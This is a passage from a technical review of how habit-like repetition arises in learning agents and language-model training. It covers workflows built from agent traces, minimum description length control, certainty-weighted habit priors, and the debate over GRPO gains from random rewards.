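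The small model answered financial questions less accurately when given complete records of earlier runs (72.0%) than when given templates (85.5%), and using the complete records cost slightly more. The model had trouble finding the useful parts of a long record.

*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) uses frequency to decide which of an agent's steps to join together. The system examines records of earlier runs, merges steps that have the same effect, and counts how many runs go from each step to the next. When enough runs take the same two steps in a row, it joins them into a "meta-tool" that the agent can call once. It then adds another step if more than half of the runs that got that far took that step next.

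For example, suppose the system joins steps into one tool only if the sequence occurs in at least 20 runs. If the agent logs in and then lists the user's playlists in 60 runs, and opens the first playlist in 40 of those, the system joins all three steps. If the agent then deletes a song in only 15 of the 40, the tool stops before that step. The system counts runs without checking whether they succeeded, so it could also store a common mistake.

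Even so, the meta-tools cut calls to the language model by up to 11.9% and raised the success rate by up to 4.2 percentage points on two benchmarks. Most of the possible harm is probably avoidable because the agent still decides when to use a meta-tool and can take the steps separately. People also wrote the rules for which steps count as equivalent. This system stores short routines and keeps the same model, while Zhang and colleagues store whole plans and switch to a cheaper model, so the smaller saving here does not mean that frequency is a worse guide than success.

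A system can also select what to learn by both success and frequency. *ChainRec* (2026), which recommends products and other items, first discards chains of reasoning that were wrong or too long. It then groups the steps that recur in the remaining chains and turns each group into a tool. Discarding the wrong chains first prevents frequent mistakes from becoming tools.

In November 2026, *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* turned records of an agent's earlier runs into complete workflows. These handled new examples of the same tasks at a small fraction of the agent's cost and time. The program that builds a workflow works only from these records, without a description of the task. If the agent always took an unnecessary but harmless step, the workflow would presumably keep it.

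## Agents that learn habits and goal-directed control together

A habit system can copy the actions that a goal-directed controller takes often, even while the controller is still learning. The controller can also learn from the habit system, so it learns habitual behaviour more easily. This speeds up learning when old behaviour suits a new goal and slows it down when the two conflict.

### Minimum description length control

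In *Minimum Description Length Control*, Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022) built an agent that trains both systems at once. The method is named after the statistical principle that the best model of some data is the one that, together with its exceptions, takes the fewest bits to write down. For example, "head for the nearest door" plus a few exceptions may describe a delivery robot's routes more briefly than a full list of them.

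In this agent, the data are its own behaviour and the model is a default policy, π_d. A separate control policy, π, chooses the actions. The agent maximises

average reward − λ × [ L(π_d) + L(π | π_d) ]

L(π_d) is the number of bits needed to describe the default policy, and L(π | π_d) is the number needed to describe how the control policy differs from it. The constant λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each bit.

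Nobody can compute the shortest possible description in general, so the working version replaces both lengths with quantities that a computer can calculate:

average reward − α × Σ π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / π_d(a|s) ) − β × C

The sum measures how much the two policies differ, and it is zero when they agree. Mahajan and Seymour used the same measure in their model of dopamine. C measures the complexity of the network that computes the default. The two measures have different scales, so each has its own weight. In most simulations, α was 0.1 and β was 1.

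Both policies run on recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. The networks have the same size and structure and receive the same inputs. The control network learns from reward minus the penalty for departing from the default. It has no explicit planner, so it is goal-directed only in the loose sense that it learns to respond to whichever goal the agent is given.

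The default network learns to match the control network, while random noise keeps it simple. The noise multiplies each connection weight by

1 + √v × ε

where ε is a random draw from a bell curve and v sets how noisy the connection is. C falls as v rises, so the default keeps a connection precise only if the precision clearly improves its match with the control policy. Connections that rarely help become too noisy to use.

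The default copies the control network's full set of probabilities, not just the actions it took. Suppose the control policy turns left with probability 0.7 and the default with probability 0.5. Training then raises the default's score for left in proportion to the difference, 0.2. A rule that copied single actions would raise the score by 0.5 after a left turn and lower it by 0.5 after a right turn, an average change of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. The average change is the same under both rules, but copying the probabilities removes the random variation that comes from which action was taken.

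Unless someone removes the control network, the agent always acts on that network's output, and the default influences behaviour only through the penalty during learning.

### Learning new goals faster

Moskovitz and colleagues first tested the agent in a simulated grid of four rooms. For 20,000 attempts, the goal appeared somewhere in two of the rooms. The researchers then erased what the control network had learned, kept the default, and moved the goal to the other two rooms. In a second test, the goal was in one of two corners and a signal pointed to it. Halfway through, the signal began to point to the empty corner.

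The table shows how much reward each agent lost after the change compared with a perfect agent, with standard errors.

| Agent | New goal locations | Reversed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple default | 108,000 ± 24,000 | 51,000 ± 17,000 |
| Default that cannot see the goal signal | 123,000 ± 25,000 | 77,000 ± 29,000 |
| No learned default | 125,000 ± 18,000 | 88,000 ± 16,000 |
| Default with no limit on complexity | 177,000 ± 11,000 | 104,000 ± 22,000 |

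The unlimited default performed worse than having no learned default, especially with new goal locations, because it had memorised the old goals. The simple default learned to ignore the goal signal and keep behaviour that was useful for most goals, such as heading for the nearest door. In the doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal, it gave the directions roughly equal probabilities. *Active inference and learning* similarly treats habits as the parts of goal-directed behaviour that stay the same.

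These results are stronger evidence that a habit should be simple than that an agent needs one. With new goal locations, the difference between the simple default and no learned default is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test in which agents were trained for 40,000 attempts with goals on half of the squares, in a checkerboard pattern, and then given goals on the other half. The agent with the simple default found a shortest route to a new goal in fewer attempts than an agent with an unlimited default.

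The evidence from a simulated two-legged walker is better. In one experiment, the walker had to stand, walk or run, and the task changed at random between attempts. The agent with the simple default earned 131,000 fewer units of reward than a perfect agent would have, and an agent without a learned default earned 146,000 fewer, with standard errors of about 1,000 and 5,000. When the tasks came one after another, the agent also mastered running sooner if it had already learned to stand and walk.

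In a related task, a habit kept an agent from learning a new goal. The agent, which had an unlimited default, learned to balance a pole and then had to swing one up from a hanging position. It never learned the swing because its default had copied the balancing movements.

The walker's success comes partly from choosing what the default copies. The default learned only from attempts that scored at least 700 points when the tasks alternated, and it started learning only halfway through each task when they came one after another. Both precautions keep the control network's early mistakes out of the habit, much as a slow learning rate does in *Habits without values*.

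Moskovitz and colleagues also proved that, as the number of tasks grows, the default comes to match the best policies on average nearly as well as the best fixed default does, or better. The upper limit on the average gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves the limit. The proof assumes that the tasks come independently from a distribution that never changes, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

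### What the default does on its own

To see what the default had learned, Moskovitz and colleagues trained an agent for 30,000 attempts in the same grid with only two goals. The instruction was to reach the top left corner 90% of the time and the bottom right corner 10% of the time. The complete agent learned to reach either goal from anywhere. When the researchers removed the control network, leaving only the default, the agent always went to the top left corner, whatever the instruction. They compare this with people with prefrontal cortex damage, who sometimes set out for a new place and end up at a familiar one.

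The default ignores the instruction because of the objective. Suppose the two goals require different turns at a junction. The best default that ignores the instruction takes the common turn 90% of the time. The control policy's divergence from this default is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, when the instruction names the common goal, and ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, when it names the rare one. The average is 0.325 nats, the same as for the perfect policy in the earlier example with the ln 9 threshold. Here α is 0.1, so the penalty for the rare turn is only 0.23 units of reward, small enough that the control network can still take it.

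The Stroop task gave a similar result. People see a colour name printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue ink, and either read the word or name the ink. Reading is the more practised response. The researchers gave the agent 80% reading trials and 20% colour-naming trials, and its default came to respond to the word alone. This is correct on every reading trial and on the half of the colour-naming trials where word and ink match, so the default was right 90% of the time without using the instruction.

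The complete agent learned both tasks. Like people, it was slowest when naming the ink color of a conflicting word. The researchers measured speed by showing the agent each stimulus up to five times and counting the showings it needed before its choice was certain enough.

In another experiment, the agent could choose between colour-naming trials in which the word conflicted with the ink 90% of the time and trials in which it conflicted 10% of the time. It preferred the trials with fewer conflicts, because departing from the default lowers its score even when it gets the answer right. A habit can therefore influence which tasks an agent takes on, as well as how it performs them.

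### Planning, perseveration and changed rewards

The two-step task separates planning from learning by cached values. In this task, the control network sometimes behaved like a planner, while the default repeated choices that had been followed by reward. The default had learned only by copying, so an agent that seems to use cached values may not store them.

This clean division appeared only with carefully chosen settings. Moskovitz and colleagues report that most settings produced a mixture, and that planning, cached-value learning or perseveration could each dominate in either network. The mixtures resemble the behavior of people and animals, but because the model can produce so many patterns, matching one of them is weak evidence for it.

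The result for perseveration is more straightforward. The agent chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time, a task in which rats tend to repeat their choices. The agent also perseverated when it had a default, but only followed reward when it had none.

Long training also made the agent slow to change, as it does in rats. Pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 half the time, and resting always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped giving any reward. At the end of 750 further trials, the agent still pressed more if it had trained longer before the change. Removing the default reduced this effect.

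A calculation shows how the penalty produces this persistence. As in the compression argument, the best control policy for a given default is

π(a) ∝ π_d(a) × exp( Q(a) / α )

where Q(a) is what the action is worth now. Suppose the default favours the lever 99 to 1 and α is 0.1. If resting is worth 0.1 more than pressing, exp(0.1/0.1) is 2.7, so the agent still presses 97% of the time. If resting is worth 0.6 more, as in another version of the task, exp(0.6/0.1) is 403 and the agent presses only 20% of the time. The habit holds when little reward is at stake and gives way when more is.

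In the first case, the habit also wears off. Once the default has copied the new control policy, the odds in favour of the lever are 36 to 1, and each further round divides them by 2.7 again. After five rounds, the agent prefers to rest. An agent that learned only by repetition would have no such pull away from the lever. The calculation assumes that the control network has accurate values for both actions, which a real learner that rarely rests may take a long time to learn.

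### A habit as a prior that goals refine

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that combines habit and planning before it picks a movement. The agent first forms an "intention", a set of four numbers, which a single policy network turns into movement. Habit and planning each produce an intention and share this network, so skills learned under one are available to the other.

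The habitual intention depends only on what the agent has seen. It acts as a prior, which the agent forms before it considers any goal. To plan, the agent takes a picture of its goal and searches for an intention that makes the following sum, called the free energy, as small as possible:

error in predicting the current view + mismatch between the predicted future view and the goal + distance from the habitual intention

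The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It limits the search to intentions similar to those the agent already uses, which is much faster than considering every possible movement.

Each intention has an average and a spread, and a small spread means that the agent is certain. If h and g are the averages of the habitual and goal-directed intentions, and σ_h and σ_g are their spreads, the agent acts on

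( h/σ_h² + g/σ_g² ) / ( 1/σ_h² + 1/σ_g² )

Suppose that for one of the four numbers, the habitual value is −1 with a spread of 0.5 and the goal-directed value is +1 with a spread of 1. The habitual value then has four times the weight, and the weighted average is −0.6. Daw, Niv and Dayan's rule would use only the more certain system, here habit. In Han and colleagues' calculation, habit first restricts the search and then contributes to this average.

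The agent stops searching once the combined spread is small enough. In the example, that spread is 1/√(4 + 1), or 0.45. Once practice has made the habit precise enough on its own, the search ends after one step, which saves computation.

### Results in a maze

Han and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated T-shaped maze, which it saw through a low-resolution 360-degree camera. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. As the agent practised going left, the habit's weight grew and the search took fewer steps.

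The researchers then removed the reward from the left exit and gave the agent a picture of the right exit as its goal, after 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps of training. They did 50 runs for each training length and looked at the first two trials after the change. Agents with the two shortest training periods changed direction significantly more often than before. With longer training, fewer agents switched. Some set off to the left and then turned round.

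When training continued, agents with more practice also took longer to learn the new route. This was only partly due to habit, because the change made their habitual intentions less certain and so they relied more on goal-directed control. Goal-directed control was also slow to adjust, probably because training had kept its intentions close to the habitual ones. Habits and planning that are learned together can therefore become outdated together, as AlphaZero's value estimates and copied policy did in the altered mazes.

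Another experiment tested goals that were not used in training. Both exits now gave the same reward, so the agents' habits led them sometimes left and sometimes right. The researchers stopped all learning and gave 12 agents goals such as reaching a place shown in a picture, seeing as much red as possible, or avoiding blue. The agents succeeded in most trials without any reward for these goals.

The test was fairly easy because the colour goals only required choosing between two familiar exits. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may fail to reach places its habits never covered. An agent that had practised only one exit would presumably find it harder to plan a route to the other.

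### Why these habits are not repetition learning

Reward trains the policy network in Han and colleagues' agent, and its effects spread through every other network that produces behaviour, so the agent's habits are reward-driven by the definitions used here. Copying has a smaller role. During training, the agent replays recorded experience and infers an intention from an earlier and a later observation. The habit system learns to predict that intention from the earlier observation alone.

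Moskovitz and colleagues' default is closer to repetition learning, since it isn't trained directly on reward. If an instructor made the control network press a lever that never produced a reward, the default would copy the pressing, provided that nothing filtered out unsuccessful attempts. In Han and colleagues' agent, reward would still push the policy network toward other movements.

Han, Li and colleagues kept the habitual prior fixed in an earlier version of their agent (*Habits and Goals in Synergy*, 2023). The agent learned its habits first, and the researchers added planning afterwards. A fixed prior cannot become more certain with practice, so that version could not reproduce the gradual shift from planning to habit, which depends on both systems learning at the same time.

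*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMS, a system that controls simulated people in three-dimensional scenes. A language model selects each character's habits from a list of 571 taken from published studies and datasets, and assigns each habit a strength between 0 and 1. GEMS doesn't include habit learning, so repeating an action doesn't strengthen the habit.

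GEMS scores each possible action as

w × Q + (1 − w) × H

where Q is a planner's estimate of how well the action serves the goal, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and H is the assigned habit strength. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The weight w falls when the character is stressed, depleted or has a lot to think about. Suppose a useful action has a Q of 0.9 and no habit strength, and a habitual one has a Q of 0.3 and a strength of 0.8. With w at 0.7, the useful action wins by 0.63 to 0.45. With w at 0.35, the habit wins by 0.63 to 0.32.

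Bao and colleagues want their characters to behave believably, so a lapse into habit may count as a success. These habits don't save computation, because the planner evaluates the habitual action along with the others.

### The errors that each way of arbitrating allows

The table compares these rules with two from earlier sections.

| Agent | How habit and goal-directed control combine | When habit has most influence | Typical error |
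|---|---|---|---|
| *Habits without values* | A weighted sum for every choice | After much repetition, when reward seems to depend little on the action | A strong habit outweighs a correct estimate of value |
| Éltető and Dayan | A bonus for habitual actions during a tree search | When the search budget is small | The search spends its budget on a familiar dead end |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | A penalty on the control policy for departing from the default | When little reward is at stake | The agent passes up small gains and avoids tasks that conflict with habit |
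| Han and colleagues | An average weighted by certainty | When the habit is precise | A precise habit outweighs a new goal and shortens the search |
| Bao and colleagues | A weighted sum that depends on the character's state | Under stress, depletion or mental load | A strong habit beats an action that the planner rates higher |

The penalty in minimum description length control has the advantage of limiting the loss. If the control network knows what each action is worth and has adjusted fully to the default, its average loss of reward on a single choice is at most

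α × ln( 1 / π_d(best action) )

When α is 0.1 and the default takes the best action 1% of the time, the limit is 0.46, no matter how much better that action is. The limit rises only slowly as the default becomes more extreme. Neither of the weighted sums has a similar limit if habit can receive nearly all the weight, as it did in the earlier example with *Habits without values*.

The agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues runs two equally large networks while it learns, and afterwards its control network does as much computation as it would without a habit. They argue that a simple default helps an agent learn new tasks, but do not claim that it reduces computation. Of the three agents this section introduces, only Han and colleagues' uses habit to shorten planning.

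That saving creates a risk that the agent will stop searching before it finds a better plan. The certainty of the habitual intention depends on what the agent sees, not on its goal, so a new goal in a familiar place does not immediately make the habit less certain. The combined spread does not directly show the conflict either, because it is the same whether the two intentions agree or point in opposite directions. Han and colleagues reply that training makes both intentions less certain when they disagree, but that correction takes time. A stopping rule that also measured the disagreement could make the agent search for longer when its habit conflicts with its goal.

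## Training language models: how updates strengthen frequent behaviour

Training with reward can also teach a model to repeat its frequent actions, even if nobody designed it to. Developers often train a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores do not separate good answers from bad ones, this procedure can still strengthen whatever the model happened to write.

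### The policy-gradient update

Most of these training methods derive from the policy gradient. The agent keeps a score θ(i), called a logit, for each action i, and the softmax rule with β = 1 turns the logits into probabilities π(i). Training moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward, Σ π(a) × r(a).

To find that direction, take the slope of the average reward with respect to each logit. The slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of ln π(a), so the slope of the average reward is

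Σ π(a) × r(a) × (slope of ln π(a))

This sum is an average over the actions that the agent takes, so a single action gives a noisy estimate of it. Under the softmax rule, the slope of ln π(a) with respect to θ(i) is 1 − π(i) if i is the action taken and −π(i) if it is not. After each action, the agent therefore changes every logit by

α × r × (x(i) − π(i))

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and x(i) is 1 for the action it took and 0 for the others.

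The term in brackets is an action prediction error, and the reward only multiplies it. If every action earns a reward of 1, the reward does not change the update, and the agent updates its logits by a repetition rule.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, that both pay 1, and the agent takes A with probability p. Taking A raises A's logit by α(1 − p) and lowers B's by the same amount. Taking B raises B's logit by αp and lowers A's by αp. Either way, the agent strengthens the action it has just taken. The expected change in A's logit is

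p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

For example, if α is 0.1 and p is 0.8, A's logit rises by 0.02 on about four trials in five and falls by 0.08 on the others.

A single run still drifts away from even odds. The first action moves the two logits 0.1 apart, and later updates don't bring them back together on average. After 100 updates, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.95. A run with a gap of that size takes one action 72% of the time, although neither action is better. This drift is weaker than that of the earlier agent that chose between two levers by habit strength alone, because that agent's small leads could grow on average.

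Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward stops the drift. The update becomes

α × (r − b) × (x(i) − π(i))

where b is the baseline. When r and b are both 1, no logit changes. A baseline does not bias learning, because x(i) − π(i) averages zero over the agent's own choices. Subtracting the same b from every reward therefore leaves the expected update as it was and alters only what each sample does.

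Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become the agent's goal. Critics reply that training can also strengthen a tendency to seek reward, since an agent with that tendency may get more of it.

### Baselines and premature commitment

Researchers used to value baselines mainly for reducing noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline can also decide whether an agent gets stuck on a poor action. Their main results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that learns faster when it knows the true slope. After taking action a, the agent changes only that action's logit, by

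α × (r − b) / π(a)

In Chung and colleagues' simplest example, one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns these rewards into 2 and 1, so pulling either lever makes the agent more likely to pull it again. The researchers ran the agent 100 times at each of three learning rates. As the learning rate increased, the share of runs in which the agent settled on the worse lever rose from 5% to 14% to 22%.

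The baseline that makes updates least noisy can also fail. Chung and colleagues tested it on an agent with three levers that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, the agent pulled the worst lever 88% of the time and the best one 0.6% of the time. When the baseline falls below 0.7, pulling the middle lever makes the agent more likely to pull it again. Some of the 15 runs ended on that lever.

All 15 runs found the best lever when the researchers raised the baseline by 0.5, but some got stuck again when they lowered it by 0.5. Raising and lowering it by the same amount adds the same noise, so noise cannot explain the difference. They also proved that any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best lever with certainty, because every pull then makes the best lever relatively more likely. An agent would have to know the payoffs in advance to choose such a baseline.

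Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a measure called the committal rate. Imagine that an agent takes the same action a at every step t, and let π_t(a) be the probability that its policy then gives to that action. The committal rate is the upper limit of the powers κ for which

t^κ × (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. A higher rate means that the policy abandons the other actions faster.

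The table shows the chance that the agent will take B next if it has taken A every time so far, with α = 0.1. Both actions again give a reward of 1.

| Times the agent has taken A | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | Either method with a baseline of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.002% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | Practically zero | 50% |

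In the first method, the chance of B eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the committal rate is 1. In the second, it shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite.

If the chance of taking another action at step t is 1/t (a committal rate of 1), the chance of never doing so between steps 2 and T is 1/T. This falls to zero as T grows, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance is 1/t² (a rate of 2), the agent has a 50% chance of repeating the same action forever from step 2. Mei and colleagues proved that an agent can be sure of finding the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. A low rate is not enough by itself, since an agent that never learns has a rate of zero.

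Mei and colleagues also proved that, without outside information about which action is best, no method in a broad class can both find the best action in every run and sometimes converge faster than 1/t. They suggest that this trade-off is why the results of practical methods based on the natural policy gradient vary so much between random starts. Their proofs assume rewards without noise.

A better baseline is the average reward of the agent's current policy. As the agent settles on one action, this average approaches that action's reward, so repeating the action strengthens it less and less. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that this baseline lowers the natural policy gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. It also proved that, with suitable learning rates, the agent is guaranteed to find the best action.

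Even with the guarantee, an agent can take a long time to switch to the best action. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, the agent started out choosing one action about 88% of the time. That action was worth 0.95, while the best of its 20 actions was worth 0.97. The agent needed about 8 million updates to switch to the best one. The delay lost little reward in this case because the two actions were worth almost the same.

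### Group rewards and clipping in GRPO

Many developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular method for this. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

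If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group's average reward is the baseline, so if all 16 answers earn the same reward, none becomes more likely.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training changes the probability of each token. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much, it compares each token's new probability with its old one. For each token, the quantity that training tries to raise is

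the smaller of (ratio × A) and (clipped ratio × A)

where the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one. Clipping replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2, in a common setting.

Clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token in a good answer once that probability passes 1.2 times its old value. A token that started at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, and one that started at 50% reaches it at 60%. A token that started at 90% never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore allows larger increases in probability for common tokens than for rare ones, which could favour frequent behaviour whatever the reward.

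### Random rewards that raised test scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what GRPO does when rewards carry no information. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

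Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by one of the researchers, lists slightly different figures for several kinds of reward.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
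| Chance | 15.8 |

The method in the second row comes closest to rewarding repetition. Training strengthens an answer because the model gives it often, and the model improves almost as much as it does with correct rewards. This can work only if the most common answer is usually right, just as a planner's past choices are a useful guide only if its errors are not all in the same direction. The result for boxed answers shows that a large gain doesn't require any information about which answers are correct.

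Unlike a constant reward without a baseline, random rewards give each answer in a group an equal chance of a negative or positive advantage. Before clipping, the updates toward and away from any answer therefore average to zero, however common the answer is, so something else must explain an average gain of 20 points.

Shao and colleagues proposed that, when rewards are random, clipping strengthens behaviour that was already common before training. Their main example is "code reasoning", in which the model writes a program as part of its answer but does not run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with random rewards. If such answers are more often correct, making them more common would raise the score. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which fits the idea that the benefit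 depends on what a model already tends to do.

### The dispute over clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether clipping caused the gains by training the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point.

Chen and colleagues calculated that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio alone does not rule out clipping as the cause of the gains. With random rewards, the ordinary part is noise that averages zero, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. At a ratio of 17, a correction that always pushed in the same direction would overtake it after about 290 (17²) updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence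 against clipping as the cause, because the gains remained.

The model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over possible answers, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater certainty cannot explain all the gains. Chen and colleagues also show that random rewards do not always concentrate a policy. With two actions and no clipping, these rewards lower the expected entropy if the more likely action has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher.

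Other models and harder problems gave mixed results. Without clipping, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, but around update 150 the updates grew so large that its performance collapsed. When Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model on difficult competition problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

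Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If a model writes G answers, n of them correct, random rewards deprive the correct answers of an expected total advantage of

n × (G − n) / G

before division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so it does not by itself favour strong models. Chen and colleagues add a second argument, that a strong model has fewer wrong answers for random rewards to strengthen. This could explain why its accuracy fluctuates less. It does not explain why accuracy should rise, because correct answers still receive an average advantage of zero.

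The gains may also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen models with random rewards and found that GRPO improved performance with one seed and reduced it with another. Two other methods, RLOO and REBEL, left performance roughly unchanged. Oertell and colleagues attribute the difference to heuristics in GRPO that make it depart from the true policy gradient. If they are right, an account based on repetition would have to explain a side effect of one family of methods, not reinforcement learning in general.

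### Memorised answers and what the model already knows

*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that the test was contaminated. Qwen's original training data may have included MATH-500 problems with their answers, in which case random rewards could raise its score by making it recall those answers more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this process inside the model and identifies layers that it credits with the switch from reasoning to memorised answers. It treats problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Problems that the model had learned to solve by reasoning would meet the same criterion, so this evidence cannot easily separate memory from reasoning.

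Training could strengthen existing tendencies even if the model had already seen the test, which is known as contamination. But the gain would then be less useful, since recalling the answers to a known test does not help with new problems. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test did not improve in the same way. Their success with the Llama model is weaker evidence for this, since they describe its base model and its teacher as contaminated too.

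*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid answers that had leaked into the training data. The checkpoint from the end of the model's main training on general text solved 2.5% of the problems. A slightly later checkpoint, saved after training on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mix of text, solved 13.5%.

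Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, using the same rewards. The table shows the average gain over 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Who wrote the answers | Earlier checkpoint's gain, in points | Later checkpoint's gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

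The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so neither the quality of the answers nor the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that a model has but does not yet use reliably.

Results varied widely between runs. In one run, the earlier checkpoint's answers raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%. That run accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average gain, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7-point average depends less on its best run, since the other 15 still average about 12 points.

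Some of the difference may come from the starting scores. If training raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5 in half the runs and lowered them by 1.5 in the other half, a model that starts at 13.5% would end at 41% or 3%, an average gain of about 9 points. One that starts at 2.5% would end at 10% or 0.6%, an average gain of about 3 points. Random drift can raise average accuracy from a low start, and raise it more for the better model, even if training has no tendency to strengthen correct answers. Drift would not explain Qwen's gains on MATH-500 as easily, because it has little or no such effect on a model that starts near 50%.

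Mao and colleagues also tested how much the prompt matters by replacing the questions with random tokens but keeping an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. When they trained a still later checkpoint on these prompts with random rewards, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Even without a problem to solve, the instruction probably led the model to write something like mathematical reasoning, which training could then strengthen.

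### Narrow and broad prompts

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, proposed that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of prompts. When the range is narrow, the model keeps producing similar answers, and random rewards reinforce the ones it already favours. Random rewards on a broad range of prompts strengthen many different behaviours and gradually erase what the model has learned.

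Researchers trained models with random rewards on either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 varied ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two maths tests after the narrow training. After the broad training, it improved very little on one test and got worse on the other. Its entropy jumped at the start of the broad training and stayed high.

OLMo 3, a newer model in the OLMo family, got worse under both the broad and the narrow training. The researchers tested a version already trained to follow instructions. During the broad training, its entropy jumped at around update 400, and its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed together. During the narrow training, its entropy fell slightly, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%. Its general-knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its instruction-following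 score from about 79% to 77%.

Clay and colleagues suggest that narrow training strengthens a model's existing tendencies, which are good in Qwen's case and bad in OLMo's. The 86% score is hard to reconcile with this, because a model that already answers most questions correctly should keep doing so if training strengthens its most common answers. Perhaps the 100 training prompts brought out worse habits than the test did, or random updates made the model worse at mathematics.

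The two sets of prompts also differed in size, so the model saw each narrow prompt far more often. Training on 10,000 different maths prompts would show whether the narrow subject or the repetition caused the different results. Even so, the result of the broad training is strong evidence that reinforcing a model's answers at random does not, in general, preserve its useful habits.

### Where repetition describes training and where it does not

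A policy-gradient update can be described as learning by repetition when every action earns the same positive reward and no baseline cancels that reward. Training that rewards a model for its own most common answer is also close to learning by repetition. Training with random rewards in GRPO is not, because an answer is as likely to be weakened as strengthened unless clipping or another part of the method favours one direction. When rewards are informative, frequency still matters because a model can learn only from answers it produces.

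Clay and colleagues measured this effect by rewarding models for writing a particular film quote. The reward was 1 for the exact quote and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling. The table shows how often each model wrote the quote.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

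Repetition alone could not reliably turn a behaviour that occurs 3.5% of the time into one that occurs almost always. The reward reinforced the quote rather than far more common responses. But a model that never wrote the quote never earned the reward and so could not learn from it.

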